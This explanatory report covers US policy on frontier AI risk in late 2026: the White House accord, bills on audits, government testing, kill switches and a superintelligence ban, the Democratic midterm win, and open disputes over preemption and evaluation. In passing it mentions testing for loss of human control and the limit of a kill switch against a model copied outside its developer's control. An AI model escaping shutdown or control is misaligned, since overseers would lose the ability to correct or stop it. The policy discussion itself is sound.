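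Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax". Two months later he ranked superintelligence with the industrial revolution, so he accepted that AI would have enormous effects but denied the danger. House Speaker Mike Johnson took the milder view that the warnings were overstated. He said that companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow themselves down if they thought progress was too fast, without forcing their competitors to do so.

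Companies cannot easily follow that advice because of the collective action problem that Hendrycks described in 2023. In CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman who lost his seat in November, used this argument to explain why the industry was asking Congress for rules. He applied it to countries too, and wanted an international agreement that included China.

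Republicans were divided. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about nearly all the proposed responses, which ranged from a ban on superintelligence to a new committee.

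On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. AP reports that the accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for later regulation. Like the commitments companies made to Biden's White House in 2023, it creates no legal duty. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had both resisted calls for the industry to slow down, but they accepted outside audits that no law required.

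### The bills before Congress

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main safety proposals would each have put a different body in charge.

| Proposal | Main duty | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Publish safety plans, submit to audits, report incidents | A new under secretary of commerce |
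| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in government testing of advanced AI | Department of Energy |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Keep a working "kill switch" | Department of Homeland Security |
| Cantwell's framework | Meet federal standards, with continuous testing and audits before release | The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards |
| Sanders and Casar bills | Pause advanced AI; never build superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

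In 2023, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal ran the Senate hearing at which Altman testified. Their bill, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal programme to test advanced systems for dangers that include loss of human control. Under that version, a developer that released a covered system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. A year later they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

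Hawley also shows that a politician's view on whether AI could cause extinction may have little effect on the laws he supports. At a hearing on 30 September, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but he promised a bill that would make companies liable for damage done by recklessly designed agents. It would also let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he rejected three things he said AI executives wanted: an antitrust exemption, permission to collaborate with each other, and a part in writing the rules. A company might need that exemption to coordinate a slowdown with its rivals, so Hawley's anger at the industry could block a measure that some of the people most afraid of AI have asked for.

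The bill that seemed most likely to pass came from talks around the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had been working on it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Reuters reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Basu describes a narrower plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. The senators had not published the text, so it is hard to say which description was more accurate.

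OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. This was two days after Amodei's essay, when the heads of the leading laboratories appeared to agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

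On the day of the White House accord, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would therefore have to wait until the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress.

The simplest of the proposals would require a kill switch. Ted Lieu, who in 2023 had wanted a commission of experts to advise Congress first, now had a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers of powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Republican senator John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect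 it or competing bills to advance. A kill switch would do little about a model that someone had copied to computers outside the developer's control, though few people object to one in principle.

Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar went furthest, with bills introduced on 23 and 24 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to The Standard, the definition covers AI that outperforms people in most intellectual fields, as well as any AI that could wipe out humanity or strip it of power. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. By contrast, the superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a ban that could be lifted if there were scientific consensus and public support.

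The bills would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, the House version would bar companies from training or fine-tuning systems at or above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A later Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely, even unintentionally, by refusing to pay for the department's staff. Supporters of a pause might welcome this, but the pause's length would then depend on budgets instead of evidence about safety.

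### The Democrats' victory

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote.

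The poll is weaker evidence of a mandate for AI safety than it seems. It covered AI and data centres together, so voters angry about electricity bills were counted with those who feared a machine takeover. In a separate AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That result is closer to the safety question, but it doesn't show what respondents wanted the government to do.

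The new majority is also too small to pass most bills on its own, because they require 60 votes in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, they would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. A federal law on frontier AI before 2029 will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

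Leaders of both parties supported one measure, restrictions on chip exports. After a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding them to the annual defence bill. Politicians who want American companies to go faster and those who want to control a dangerous technology can both support limits on sales to a rival, but rules for American laboratories don't serve both aims in the same way.

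### What was still open on 4 December

At the start of December, several AI bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, were circulating in Congress. AP reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act disagreed over preemption. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced the bill's limit on state laws with a federal minimum. States could keep laws that were more protective than the federal one, which would override weaker laws. She also wanted disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version gave companies that wanted a single set of rules much less reason to support the bill. The outline also left open who would decide whether a state law was more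 protective.

At a conference in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia and the heads of EPIC and the industry's trade association agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about preemption, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and the states to keep control of matters such as fraud and deepfakes. Of the original three-year freeze, Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The trade association's Matt Schruers replied that preemption was not a goal in itself and that companies needed a harmonised national approach.

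Mandatory evaluation had more support than any other binding requirement on the laboratories, at least among Democrats. Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, would have government and independent experts test models continuously, with audits before release. John Hickenlooper of Colorado called for "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" in a letter of 19 November to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, neither of whom he had yet endorsed (Hickenlooper, 2026). One of them, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026), and promised basic safety legislation within 100 days. *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (IBTimes UK) reports that his plan also covered risks from models that a company never intends to release. That provision would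 address a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

Supporters of evaluation had not yet agreed on what should happen after a bad result. A government might publish it, sue the developer afterwards or forbid the release. Cantwell relied on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* praised this choice because NIST guidance is usually voluntary. But Cantwell wanted auditors to verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing a model. If meeting the standards became a condition of release, Cato's reason for praising the choice would no longer apply.

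Democrats disagreed about which committee should write the law. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee in the Senate, and Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, though he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel to protect their own jurisdiction. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer had not said whether he wanted a new committee.

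Schumer had tried to organise the Senate's work on AI once before. As majority leader in 2023, he held nine closed meetings with technology executives, researchers and others, which led to a report recommending at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation. Few rules followed. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) blames the secrecy, arguing that it kept the press and the public from understanding the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Several bodies now have their own AI proposals and reasons to defend them, which may make a single plan harder to agree on than in 2023.

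Both parties were divided over whether to slow development. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech at the beginning of December and planned to reintroduce his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A new campaign group, Irreplaceable, wanted to halt all frontier development to give Congress time to write good laws. Hickenlooper went less far, asking the Senate to "consider banning" AI systems that improve themselves while also looking for ways to promote competition and open-source innovation. Trahan would only require companies to disclose and audit work on such systems. Trump still opposed anything that might hold the industry back, and any bill to slow it down would need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
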